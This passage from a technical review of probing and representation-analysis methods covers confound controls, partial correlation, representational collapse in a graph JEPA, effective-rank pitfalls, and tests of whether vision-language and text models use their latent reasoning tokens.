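In simulations without contamination, a test based on the probe's largest advantage over the surface classifier at any layer gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With 1,200 features and the same number of examples, the surface classifier overfitted and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the probe seem better by comparison. A long list of surface features therefore does not guarantee a strong reference classifier.

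Braun's remedy was to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. Each layer gets a weight $w_\ell$, and because the weights sum to zero, the surface term cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{surface}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{BA}_\ell.$$

But surface differences can become easier or harder to read with depth. To correct for this, Braun splits the comparison set into two halves that differ in surface features, measures the same contrast between them, and subtracts it. This worked in simulation, but in four audits of deliberately contaminated models, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's null distribution. Allowing for that variation raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

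### Controlling for confidence

Some confounds come from the network's output instead of the prompt. For example, a probe may predict a language model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The probe may only be detecting the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any token, which is available from the output without a probe.

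Partial correlation measures what is left after one accounts for confidence. Replace every quantity by its rank, predict the probe's scores from confidence with a linear regression, and keep the errors. Do the same for the loss, then correlate the two sets of errors. With a single control $c$, the result for probe score $s$ and loss $\ell$ is

$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

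For example, if the score and the loss correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at −0.7 with confidence, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is only $0.01/0.51 \approx 0.02$.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured the correlation between probe score and loss while controlling for confidence and for activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and controlling for confidence alone produced the same drop. Also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution lowered the correlation to 0.211.

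The part of the correlation explained by the network's confidence is real, because the network does compute that confidence, but it is redundant for a monitor that already has access to the output. The raw correlation is therefore the right measure of whether the activations contain information about likely errors. Deciding whether a probe is worth adding to a monitor requires the partial correlation, which controls for confidence.

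### Predicting activations from several features

Encoding probes predict the activations from known features of the input, the reverse of what ordinary probes do. The reverse-predictivity measure for random networks also works in this direction. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fit a ridge regression from several groups of features together to the activations and measure the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, on held-out data. Then they leave out one group and refit. The rise in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond the others.

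In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show which feature matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe compares features on one scale by measuring how much the unexplained variance in the representation rises when each is left out. Leaving out the phonetic or acoustic features raised it more than leaving out the speaker's identity did. The reverse was true in a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In that version's top layers, almost all the variance went unexplained without the speaker labels, and phonetic features contributed almost nothing, even though a probe could still decode speech sounds there.

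Shen and colleagues also used the method to separate syntax from word identity in BERT. Removing syntactic features from the regression increased the unexplained variance even when word vectors remained, so the syntactic signal was not entirely a by-product of word identity. Conditional probing tests something similar by giving the word vector to an ordinary probe. A comparable regression for evaluation awareness could include format, length and topic alongside the test-or-deployment label.

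Each group's contribution depends on how richly the group describes its feature. For example, a detailed vector of sound probabilities explains more variance than a single label for the most likely sound. When two groups overlap, leaving out either one has little effect because the other provides the shared information.

### When subtraction removes the signal

All of these corrections need data in which the confound does not perfectly predict the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They took each kind of problem from a different benchmark, and a linear probe distinguished the three with 100% accuracy. They then used ridge regression to remove the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response.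 Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

But the benchmark and the reasoning label were identical in these data, so the regression removed the label too. Subtracting each benchmark's average activation leaves three groups with the same mean. If the groups are equal in size, the best logistic probe has all-zero weights and performs at chance. The result would have been the same even if the model did represent three kinds of reasoning, apart from small remnants due to the ridge penalty. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length.

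If format only partly predicts the label, some of the signal remains after controlling for format. For example, if 95% of test prompts and 5% of deployment prompts use a benchmark format, and there are equal numbers of test and deployment prompts, format and label have a correlation of 0.9. Regressing the label on format then leaves $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the label's variance, mostly from the few prompts whose format is unusual for their label. In Devbunova's standard training set, the correlation was 1, so no statistical correction could have separated format from context without the two additional sets of prompts.

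## A collapsed graph model that passes its health checks

A probe can accurately measure its intended property and still make a faulty representation look healthy, if that property is too coarse to reveal what the representation has lost. The risk is greatest in self-supervised training, where a network learns from unlabelled data. Some self-supervised objectives have solutions that ignore most of the input, and researchers use probes to check that training has not ended in one of them.

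### Why a model that predicts its own representations can collapse

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of an input and predicts the representation of the hidden part from the rest. The target comes from a network too, usually a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The prediction error can therefore fall either because the predictions improve or because the targets become easier to predict. If the encoder gives every input the same vector, the predictor only has to output that vector.

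*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant nonzero vector reaches the lowest possible value, −1, of a loss equal to minus the cosine similarity between prediction and target. Many methods use a stop-gradient, which treats the target as fixed when calculating how to update the weights. This can steer training away from a constant solution, but that solution still has the lowest possible loss, so a low training loss is not evidence against collapse.

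Collapse can also be partial. *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2025) describes intracluster collapse, a form of conditional collapse in which the variation within some clusters nearly vanishes. Supervised classifiers show a similar pattern, neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to the class average. This loses information that other tasks, such as image segmentation, would need (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

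Besides a linear probe, the usual check is effective rank. Put the representations of many inputs in a matrix, subtract the average vector, and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$. Then

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

If $k$ directions have equal spread and the others have none, the effective rank is $k$. RankMe, a popular version, does not subtract the average.

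This formula gives weak directions a lot of weight. Suppose a 128-dimensional representation separates three categories along two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Within a category, it varies only along the other 126 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. Two inputs from the same category have almost the same vector, and variation within categories makes up only 0.6% of the total variance. The effective rank is still 19.3, because the 126 small singular values add up. The variance-based version used earlier for random networks gives 2.03.

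### Zero bits out of 14.4

In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained a JEPA on a graph of 57,903 scientific papers. Each paper's claims, method, result, evidence and implications are separate nodes. A frozen sentence encoder turns each node's text into a vector, and a graph network combines the vectors of linked nodes. In training, the model predicts the representation of one hidden aspect of a paper (its claims, method or result) from the others, given a cue that identifies the hidden aspect.

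The trained model looked healthy. A linear probe predicted which of 488 fields a paper belonged to with an accuracy of 0.871, although the most common field covers less than 5% of papers. The effective rank of the node representations was 18 on average and 47 for methods, out of a possible 128.

Rabby and Auer then tested whether the predictions matched the right papers. For each of 4,000 papers, they compared the model's prediction with the true representations of the same aspect in all 57,903 papers and ranked these by cosine similarity. If the correct paper has rank $r$ among $N$ candidates, the number of bits recovered is

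$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{1}{N}\log_2 N! - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 r].$$

The first term is the average of $\log_2 r$ under a random ranking, so the expected score at chance is exactly zero. A perfect ranking always has $r = 1$ and recovers 14.379 bits. Each doubling of the correct paper's rank lowers the score by one bit.

The model recovered 0.00 bits. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.00019, compared with 0.000199 expected by chance, and a permutation test gave p = 0.98. A high p-value does not prove that performance is exactly at chance, but with 4,000 queries the sampling error is only about 0.02 bits.

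Three other methods show that the task is easy. They were tested on a slightly larger set of papers, with a ceiling of 14.385 bits. Averaging the raw sentence vectors of a paper's visible aspects, with no training, recovered 14.281 bits. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, recovered 14.335, and a predictor of the same architecture, trained on the raw sentence vectors, recovered 14.220. The two methods based on vectors used a larger sentence encoder than the collapsed model. With the collapsed model's own encoder, the untrained average still recovered 13.865 bits, so the model's input clearly identified the paper.

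### The same vector for every method section

To see what the representations encoded instead, Rabby and Auer measured how much of the variance lay between papers and how much between aspects.

| Share of variance | Raw sentence vectors | Trained representations |
|---|---|---|
| Between papers | 86.05% | 0.39% |
| Between aspects | 0.40% | 99.61% |

The raw vectors come from the larger sentence encoder, so the columns are not a strict before-and-after comparison. The raw shares for the model's own encoder are blank in the study's table.

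The trained model had come close to giving every claim one vector, every method another and every result a third. Rabby and Auer prove that this is a global optimum of the objective. Let $c$ be the visible context, including the cue, let $t$ be the hidden part, and let $a(t)$ be its aspect. The loss is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(c) - g(t)\|^2,$$

where $f$ produces the prediction and $g$ the target. Choose any three vectors $\gamma(\text{claim})$, $\gamma(\text{method})$ and $\gamma(\text{result})$. Let $g$ output $\gamma(a(t))$ and ignore the text, and let $f$ look up the same vector from the cue. Prediction and target are then always equal, so $R = 0$, and a squared error cannot be lower. The slowly updated copy causes no difficulty. Once the weights stop changing, it is identical to the encoder, so both sides can use the same three vectors.

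If the context determines the hidden part, another optimum keeps every paper distinct. Let $g$ give each hidden part its own vector, and let $f$ infer the hidden part from the context and output the same vector. The loss is zero for both solutions, even though they differ by all 14.4 bits.

The argument requires the targets themselves to be learned. If the targets were the raw sentence vectors, ignoring the paper would raise the loss, because the visible aspects predict those vectors well. The proof also doesn't explain why training reached the collapsed optimum. One measure of effective rank was already at its final value before training began, so training may have failed to build up information about paper identity rather than destroyed it. Rabby and Auer planned to settle this by measuring the variance shares at every checkpoint, but they report only the last checkpoint in their table.

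### Why the checks missed it

A probe for a coarse label cannot detect the loss of finer information. For example, if an encoder gave each field its own vector, shared by every paper in that field, a probe for field would be perfectly accurate. But the vectors could not distinguish the roughly 119 papers within each field, and retrieval would fall about 5.5 bits short of the ceiling.

The actual model failed more badly, since its predictions did not even narrow the search to the right field. Rabby and Auer suggest that the probe succeeded because fields correlate with aspects. But every paper in the pool has all three aspects, so knowing the aspect does not help predict the field. If each aspect had only one vector, the probe would have scored below 5%. So the encoder's representations must have kept some information about the paper, presumably in the small remaining variance, which a probe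 can amplify with large weights.

The retrieval test has no fitted weights and uses the model's predictions, which hardly varied. The average prediction vector was 162 times as long as the typical distance between a prediction and that average. The test's result of 0.00 bits means that the predictions do not identify papers. Rabby and Auer's broader claim, that the representation has no usable information about individual papers, conflicts with their own probe.

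Effective rank missed the collapse because they measured it within each aspect. The figure of 18 is the average of 5.4 for claims, 47.4 for methods and 2.0 for results. Within one aspect, effective rank measures how evenly the variation is spread, regardless of its size, so shrinking all the variation a thousandfold would leave it unchanged. When they combined each aspect's nodes into one vector and apparently measured all three aspects together, the effective rank was 1.97. Conditional collapse should produce a value like this, since three points span two dimensions. The value is far below the conventional threshold of 10, so a rank check on those vectors would have detected the problem.

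Rabby and Auer whitened the sentence vectors before training, which raised the effective rank of the inputs to 311 out of 384. The between-paper share of variance in the trained representations rose from 0.39% to 9.86%, and the probe's accuracy fell from 0.871 to 0.755. The model still recovered 0.00 bits, because the collapsed optimum needs only the aspect, which the cue supplies whether or not the inputs are whitened.

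Transformations applied after training, including whitening, gained at most 0.4 bits. If all queries are the same vector, they all produce the same ranking, and transforming the space cannot change that.

The variance shares don't fully explain the failure. In Rabby and Auer's simulation of retrieval, a representation with 90% of its variance between aspects still recovered 12.2 of 12.8 bits. The whitened model had about the same share but recovered nothing, so its nearly constant predictions are the better explanation.

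### The repair and the second trap

The repair subtracted each aspect's average from the training targets, so the model could no longer do well by identifying only the aspect. It also replaced the regression loss with a contrastive one (InfoNCE), which rewards a prediction for being closer to its own target than to the other targets in the batch.

| Loss | Aspect averages removed | Training steps | Bits recovered |
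|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | No | 3,000 | 14.289 |
| Contrastive | Yes | 3,000 | 14.359 |
| Regression | Yes | 3,000 | 0.307 |
| Contrastive | Yes | 20,000 | 14.377 |
| None (average of raw vectors) | – | – | 13.865 |

Changing only the loss shifted the result by 14.05 bits. The regression run had a nearly perfect training loss of about $10^{-25}$. Removing the aspect averages did not keep it from collapsing, because the prediction and target can still match if both are constant.

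It is still unclear why the contrastive loss also recovered 0.00 bits in Rabby and Auer's first round of experiments. They argue that those batches mixed the three aspects, so the model could succeed by identifying only the right aspect. But identifying the aspect doesn't help the model choose among several targets of the same aspect, so it cannot give the lowest contrastive loss. In the later runs, the contrastive loss worked almost as well when the averages were not removed. Some other difference between the two rounds must have mattered.

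The repaired model's nearly perfect score is little evidence that it has learned how a paper's parts fit together. The graph links every method to its paper's result and every result to each of the paper's claims. The number of nodes of each type therefore determines all the links within a paper, so these links add no information to the text. Only citations between papers can't be determined this way, and there are only 0.2 per paper. The untrained average already reached 96.4% of the ceiling, because different parts of a paper share a topic and vocabulary.

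Rabby and Auer compared the number of bits recovered in each run with the run's score on a separate probe intended to measure reasoning. Over ten successful runs they found no reliable relationship, and the run with the fewest bits, 11.808, scored highest on the reasoning probe.

Another, harder target was whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The model reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0000, but only because the graph used different types of link for the two kinds of evidence. With those links hidden, it scored 0.8535, no better than the plain cosine similarity between claim and evidence. About 26% of the links to contradicting evidence led to duplicated placeholder text.

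All of this evidence comes from one collection of papers. Rabby and Auer's version of Graph-JEPA also scored 0.686 on MUTAG, a standard graph benchmark, compared with the original method's published 0.874. The proof applies to any objective of this form, but it is unknown how often such models collapse in practice.

### Changing the rank without changing a prediction

Effective rank also has a more general weakness, which follows from a result in Sevetlidis (2026), *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. The paper splits a network into a representation $h$ and a head $c$ that turns it into predictions. The fibre of a predictor is the set of all permitted pairs $(h, c)$ that produce its predictions. Sevetlidis proves that the predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when the property has the same value for every pair in the fibre.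 That value can then be assigned to the predictor itself. If two pairs differ in the property, the predictions are not enough to tell which pair is inside the network.

Many properties fail this test. Append any extra features $q(x)$ to the representation and let the head ignore them:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

Every prediction stays the same, but the representation now contains $q$. Sevetlidis did this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and tested whether a probe could identify which transformation, such as a rotation or colour change, had been applied to a picture.

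| Representation | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 features | 15.90 | 59.5% |
| With 128 features trained to encode the transformation | 20.11 | 79.1% |
| With 128 random features | 38.73 | 59.4% |

The classifier's accuracy was 93.13% in all three cases. Random features raised the effective rank most but added nothing the probe could use. On STL-10, a similar dataset, they raised the rank from 11.18 to 46.01.

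The construction is artificial, since engineers don't normally add noise that the head ignores, but low rank can be harmless in ordinary training too. On a task with two classes of birds, Sevetlidis trained one network normally and another with a narrow bottleneck. The normal network had an effective rank of 35.7 and an accuracy of 87.7%, while the bottlenecked one had an effective rank of 1.9 and an accuracy of 88.3%. A probe could still predict the picture's background from the low-rank representation with 82.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.7% from the normal one.

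### What effective rank can still do

Effective rank is still useful for detecting dimensional collapse. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), it stayed low throughout training in runs that had neither a contrastive loss nor a regulariser. Because a healthy value depends on the model and task, comparing against a reference run is safer than using a fixed threshold. *SADL* (2026) compares each run with a reference run with the same random seed, and records a drop only if a bootstrap confidence interval lies entirely below the reference.

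Rank is a rougher guide to quality. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, evaluated 260 vision models and found that the reliability of every label-free measure they tested depended on the architecture and training objective. They suspect that effective rank reliably detects collapse but misses quality because it counts every high-variance direction, whether or not that direction helps separate classes. *IdEst* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between RankMe and accuracy on downstream tasks across a set of large pretrained models. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), ordering the brain-scan models by effective rank did not match ordering them by diagnostic performance.

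Within a single training run, rank can rise while the encoder loses information that probes could previously read. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small JEPA-style encoders on generated images with three known factors and probed for those factors throughout training. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the probes' average $R^2$ fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Nonlinear probes showed the same decline. One combination of the three factors had become harder to read, while the other combinations stayed readable. In every declining run that Kakati checked, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline, and its $R^2$ was typically 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint.

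## Latent visual tokens that barely change with the image

Rabby and Auer's graph model failed because its predictions were nearly the same for every paper. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in some vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Before answering, these models produce a short sequence of continuous vectors called latent tokens. The tokens are meant to serve as a mental sketch, holding visual detail that is hard to put into words.

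A language model normally turns its final representation into a word and takes that word as its next input. After a learned start marker, a latent-reasoning model feeds the representation itself back in instead. It does this for a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12, and then an end marker returns it to ordinary text. Each training example includes an intermediate image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. An encoder turns this image into target vectors $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_K$, called oracle tokens. The loss is typically

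$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\gamma}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat{z}_k, z^*_k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the error in predicting words, $\hat{z}_k$ is the model's own token, and $\ell$ is a squared error or cosine distance. A second stage of reinforcement learning often follows, which rewards correct answers and drops the oracle tokens.

### How similar the tokens are

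In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three such models: Monet, LVR and Mirage. For the first two, they drew 100 questions from five benchmarks, so that both the image and the question varied across examples. They compared the latent tokens at the same position in different examples. The cosine similarity was consistently high and rose with each step, while the models' ordinary text and image tokens had low similarity. They concluded that the latent tokens encode little information about the image or the question.

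Guo, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Visual Memory*, 2026) report that latent tokens in the models Monet and ILVR have average similarities of 0.96 to 0.97, although their appendix describes ILVR's first training stage as strongly diverse. They also built a method, MVH, to give latent tokens the best chance of holding visual content. Half of its training targets summarise the whole image and its nine regions, and the other half represent the parts most relevant to the question. MVH's tokens had an average similarity of 0.68.

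In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) also compared generated tokens with oracle tokens. For each of 300 examples from VisCoT, a dataset of questions with annotated image regions, they ranked all the oracle tokens by similarity to the generated ones. The last column below shows how often the matching oracle tokens were in the top ten, with the chance rate in brackets.

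| Model | Similarity among generated tokens | Similarity among oracle tokens | Match in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 6.9% (3.3%) |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 10.0% (3.3%) |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.3% (3.3%) |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.0% (3.3%) |
| LanteRn, retrained on rotated shapes | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.2% (2.4%) |

Viveiros and colleagues call this a collapse to a narrow region, but some clustering is expected. If the input doesn't fully determine the target, a model minimises squared error by predicting the average of the plausible targets, and these averages vary less than the targets do.

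### What a similarity of 0.97 leaves

Suppose that the token for input $i$ is $h_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the same for every input and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero. The expected dot product of two tokens is $\|\mu\|^2$, because the other terms average out. If the tokens all have about the same length, the expected cosine similarity is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(h_i, h_j)] \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2}.$$

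A similarity of 0.97 means that about 3% of the squared length differs between inputs, but that 3% can encode many facts about a picture. Suppose a token's first coordinate is always $\sqrt{0.97}$, and each of 100 others is $+\sqrt{0.0003}$ or $-\sqrt{0.0003}$ depending on a different yes-or-no fact about the picture. If the facts are independent and evenly split, the similarity between tokens from different pictures averages 0.97, yet the signs of a token's coordinates encode all 100 facts. As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the high similarity comes from a constant coordinate, which centring removes.

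Ordinary language models can also have a large shared component. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity between different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Averaging over tokens raises this similarity because it shrinks the independent parts and leaves the shared part unchanged. If single tokens have a similarity of 0.2 and their differences are independent, averages over 20 tokens have a similarity of $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/20)$, or 0.83. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this effect can dominate comparisons between languages whose texts split into different numbers of tokens.

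The formula also implies that a smaller shared component would lower the similarity even if the part that depends on the input stayed the same. *MOBA-VL* (2026), which presents a model that commentates on video games, compares latent tokens for five images. The average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) was 0.063 for the new model and 0.020 for a baseline. The paper takes this as greater dependence on the input, but a smaller shared component could also explain it.

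None of the three visual studies describes centring the vectors or training a probe on them. Their similarity scores therefore show that the tokens share a large component, but not that they lack information about the image. The retrieval results suggest that some information about the input remains. If a model generated the same tokens for every example, every ranking would be the same, and exactly 10 of the 300 examples (3.3%) would have their match in the top ten. For LVR, 30 did (10%), which is too many to be chance. The lowest rate among the models tested on VisCoT, 5.7% for LanteRn after reinforcement learning, could be chance.

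This information need not come from the image, because the question often mentions the object in the crop. Researchers could separate the image's contribution from the question's by keeping the question fixed and changing only the picture. They could also centre the tokens at each position, train a probe on them for some visual detail, and compare it with a probe given only the question. Centring might also improve retrieval, since a large shared component can push the same few oracle tokens to the top of every ranking.

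Viveiros and colleagues also found that generated tokens were almost always closer to unrelated generated tokens than to their own oracle tokens. This could happen simply because the two sets have different averages, so it is weak evidence about how much information the tokens contain.

### Replacing the tokens

Researchers can separately test whether a model uses its latent tokens by replacing them. Li and colleagues set all of Monet's latent tokens to one fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

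Li and colleagues replaced the latent tokens in four ways at each of Mirage's two training stages. Seven of the eight results were within a percentage point of normal accuracy, but setting the tokens to nearly zero in the second stage cut accuracy from 77.0% to 35.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the model repeating itself. It probably came from the vectors being unusually small, since replacing the tokens with random noise lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

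Viveiros and colleagues found a clearer case of this in Monet after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, Monet scored 70.2% with its own tokens. Replacing them with noise or zeros, or removing them, lowered the score to between 33% and 42%, but tokens made from a crop of an unrelated image gave 69.8%. The score therefore barely depended on which image the tokens came from, as long as they resembled latent tokens.

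Across four models and three benchmarks, no model did significantly better with its own tokens than with every one of four uninformative replacements. This is a demanding test of reliance, since a model fails it if even one replacement does about as well, and two of the benchmarks have fewer than 300 questions, which makes differences harder to detect. But the third has 3,000, so a large effect of the tokens' content would probably have shown up there. Supplying the oracle tokens raised scores by only zero to four points, so the poor quality of the generated tokens cannot be the only problem.

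Guo and colleagues replaced the latent tokens with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points. For Monet after fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.7 points on every benchmark, so the tokens' contents may have had a small effect. These replacements change only the vectors that enter the network. At later layers, the same positions can still gather information from the image through attention.

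Li and colleagues compared latent tokens with written descriptions of the same visual steps. They trained a model called CapImagine to write such descriptions, and when they altered the text, its accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had another language model rewrite the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, whereas they only made the latent tokens uninformative.

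### Answering without the image

If the tokens hold usable visual information, a model should be able to answer questions from them without the image. Li and colleagues wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about image regions that Monet had already examined, and gave the model only the latent tokens and the question. It did worse than guessing from the question text alone. With the image, it got 23 of the 30 right.

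They call this a probing analysis, but they did not train a probe. The test shows that Monet itself cannot answer new questions from these tokens. A decoder trained for the purpose might still recover the details.

Guo and colleagues blanked the image and inserted the latent tokens that MVH had produced when it could see it. On V*, accuracy was 0.845 with the image, 0.228 without it and 0.276 with the inserted tokens. The share of the gap recovered was

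$$\frac{0.276 - 0.228}{0.845 - 0.228} = 0.078,$$

or 7.8%. This comes from 58 examples, and the difference is 16 correct answers instead of 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from −15.2% to 28.6%, so the tokens may have contributed nothing or more than a quarter of what was missing. Guo and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence only.

Guo and colleagues also moved tokens from one example (the donor) to another at an early, middle or late layer. Because these were real tokens from the same model, this avoids the problem of unfamiliar vectors. If the tokens carried an answer, the model should sometimes switch to the donor's answer. Six versions of the models did so 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, which Guo and colleagues stress is below the 25% expected by chance.

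A baseline of 25% is too high for a model that still receives its own image. Suppose the model ignores the inserted tokens and answers 67% of its questions correctly, about the average here. If the donor's answer is always wrong for the new question and errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, the model will give the donor's answer 11% of the time. The observed rates are close to this, which is consistent with the tokens having little effect, though a small transfer of information could go undetected.

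### Training a model to need its tokens

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models ignore latent tokens because of their training data. A crop contains only what is already in the full image, so a model gains little by learning to use it. To test this, they trained LanteRn on three kinds of data and compared it with a model that had blank placeholders instead of latent tokens.

In the first version, the model saw the whole image. In the second, it saw the image with the relevant region masked, so only the oracle tokens provided that region. The third used shapes like Tetris pieces. The model saw one shape and a rotated copy, and had to choose the picture that showed another shape rotated in the same way. Here the oracle tokens came from a picture of the rotation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

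| Tokens supplied at test time | Whole image | Masked image | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle tokens | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Tokens from another example | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Model trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

With whole images, the placeholders worked as well as the oracle tokens. On the other two tasks, the model relied heavily on the tokens' content, so the architecture can use latent tokens when they supply something the input doesn't. The masked task is artificial because the image alone is not enough to solve it. The rotated shapes are a more realistic test, but there the oracle tokens give the model much of what it would otherwise have to work out itself.

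The model itself could not produce useful tokens for the rotated shapes. Its accuracy with its own tokens was 33%, about the same as with placeholders. Viveiros and colleagues suggest that errors build up as each token feeds into the next, but in LVR this explains only a small part of the mismatch between generated tokens and their targets. Supplying the first six oracle tokens raised the seventh generated token's similarity to its target from 0.43 to 0.48.

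The rotated shapes also show that highly similar tokens can still carry information about the image. The oracle tokens for different examples had an average similarity of 0.90, yet exchanging them reduced accuracy from 86% to 30%, which is near chance. Accuracy therefore depended on the part that differed between examples, about a tenth of the squared length. By contrast, MVH's tokens varied much more, with a similarity of 0.68, but replacing them hardly affected its answers.

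### Markers that never change

If the contents matter so little, the benefit of latent tokens must come from something else. Guo and colleagues separated the tokens from the two markers around them. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with the whole latent block but incorrectly without it, and counted how many it still got right with only the markers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{gained questions still correct with markers alone}}{\text{questions gained with the whole block}}.$$

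Coverage was 78% to 100% on every benchmark for both versions of MVH and ILVR. For Monet, it was 45% to 90% after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it was 0% to 62%, but the sets contained only 2 to 29 questions.

These percentages describe individual questions, not the overall gain in accuracy. Guo and colleagues' averages imply that removing the whole block lowered MVH's accuracy by about 9 points after fine-tuning but did not lower it after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the questions answered correctly only without the block offset those answered correctly only with it.

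A marker's input vector is the same for every image, so it contains no information about the image. But setting the markers to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in fine-tuned MVH and 65.1 points in the first stage of ILVR. Both models then kept starting new latent blocks without finishing. The markers seem to control when latent generation starts and stops. In the second stage of ILVR and in Monet, zeroing them lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, although all these models had similar accuracy on V*.

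The latent block may also help by changing how the model attends to the image. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was more concentrated during latent steps than during answering. Guo and colleagues removed the block and gave the answer tokens the attention pattern from the latent steps. This recovered 36% to 47% of the extra questions the model had answered correctly with the block. An equally concentrated pattern at random locations recovered 33% to 42%, so there is no clear evidence that the location of the attention mattered.

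### Latent reasoning in text

Studies of text-only models have reported both collapsed tokens and tokens with decodable content. Coconut trains a language model to replace written reasoning steps with latent tokens. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) applied Coconut to Llama-3.1-8B and plotted the tokens for 20 examples along their main directions of variation. After two steps, the points for different examples nearly coincided. Coconut's accuracy on four arithmetic benchmarks averaged 41.5%, against 61.7% for written reasoning. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The plot also shows much more spread-out tokens from other methods, so small differences between Coconut's tokens may not be visible in it, even if a trained probe could read them.

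Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained probes on a small transformer trained with CODI, a method that teaches latent tokens to reproduce the effect of written reasoning. Each problem was a short chain of calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, adding one and keeping the remainder after division by 50. In the two-step version, a linear probe could read the intermediate result at each of the six latent positions.

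To test which positions mattered, Liang and Pan changed one of the first two input numbers and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the first latent position recovered about 80% of the answers and restoring the second recovered about 70%, but restoring later positions recovered none. In another test, they let the model read from only one latent position when answering, and any of the first four preserved most of the accuracy. The third and fourth positions may therefore have held a usable copy of the result. The probe could also read the result at the last two positions, but neither test found that the model used it there.

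Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found with both a centred similarity measure and a trained linear map that latent tokens closely matched the representations of written reasoning steps. But removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of answers. Moving them from one problem to another changed 2.5%, whereas moving written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues describe the latent-token result as a transfer of reasoning plans, which is hard to reconcile with such a small effect.

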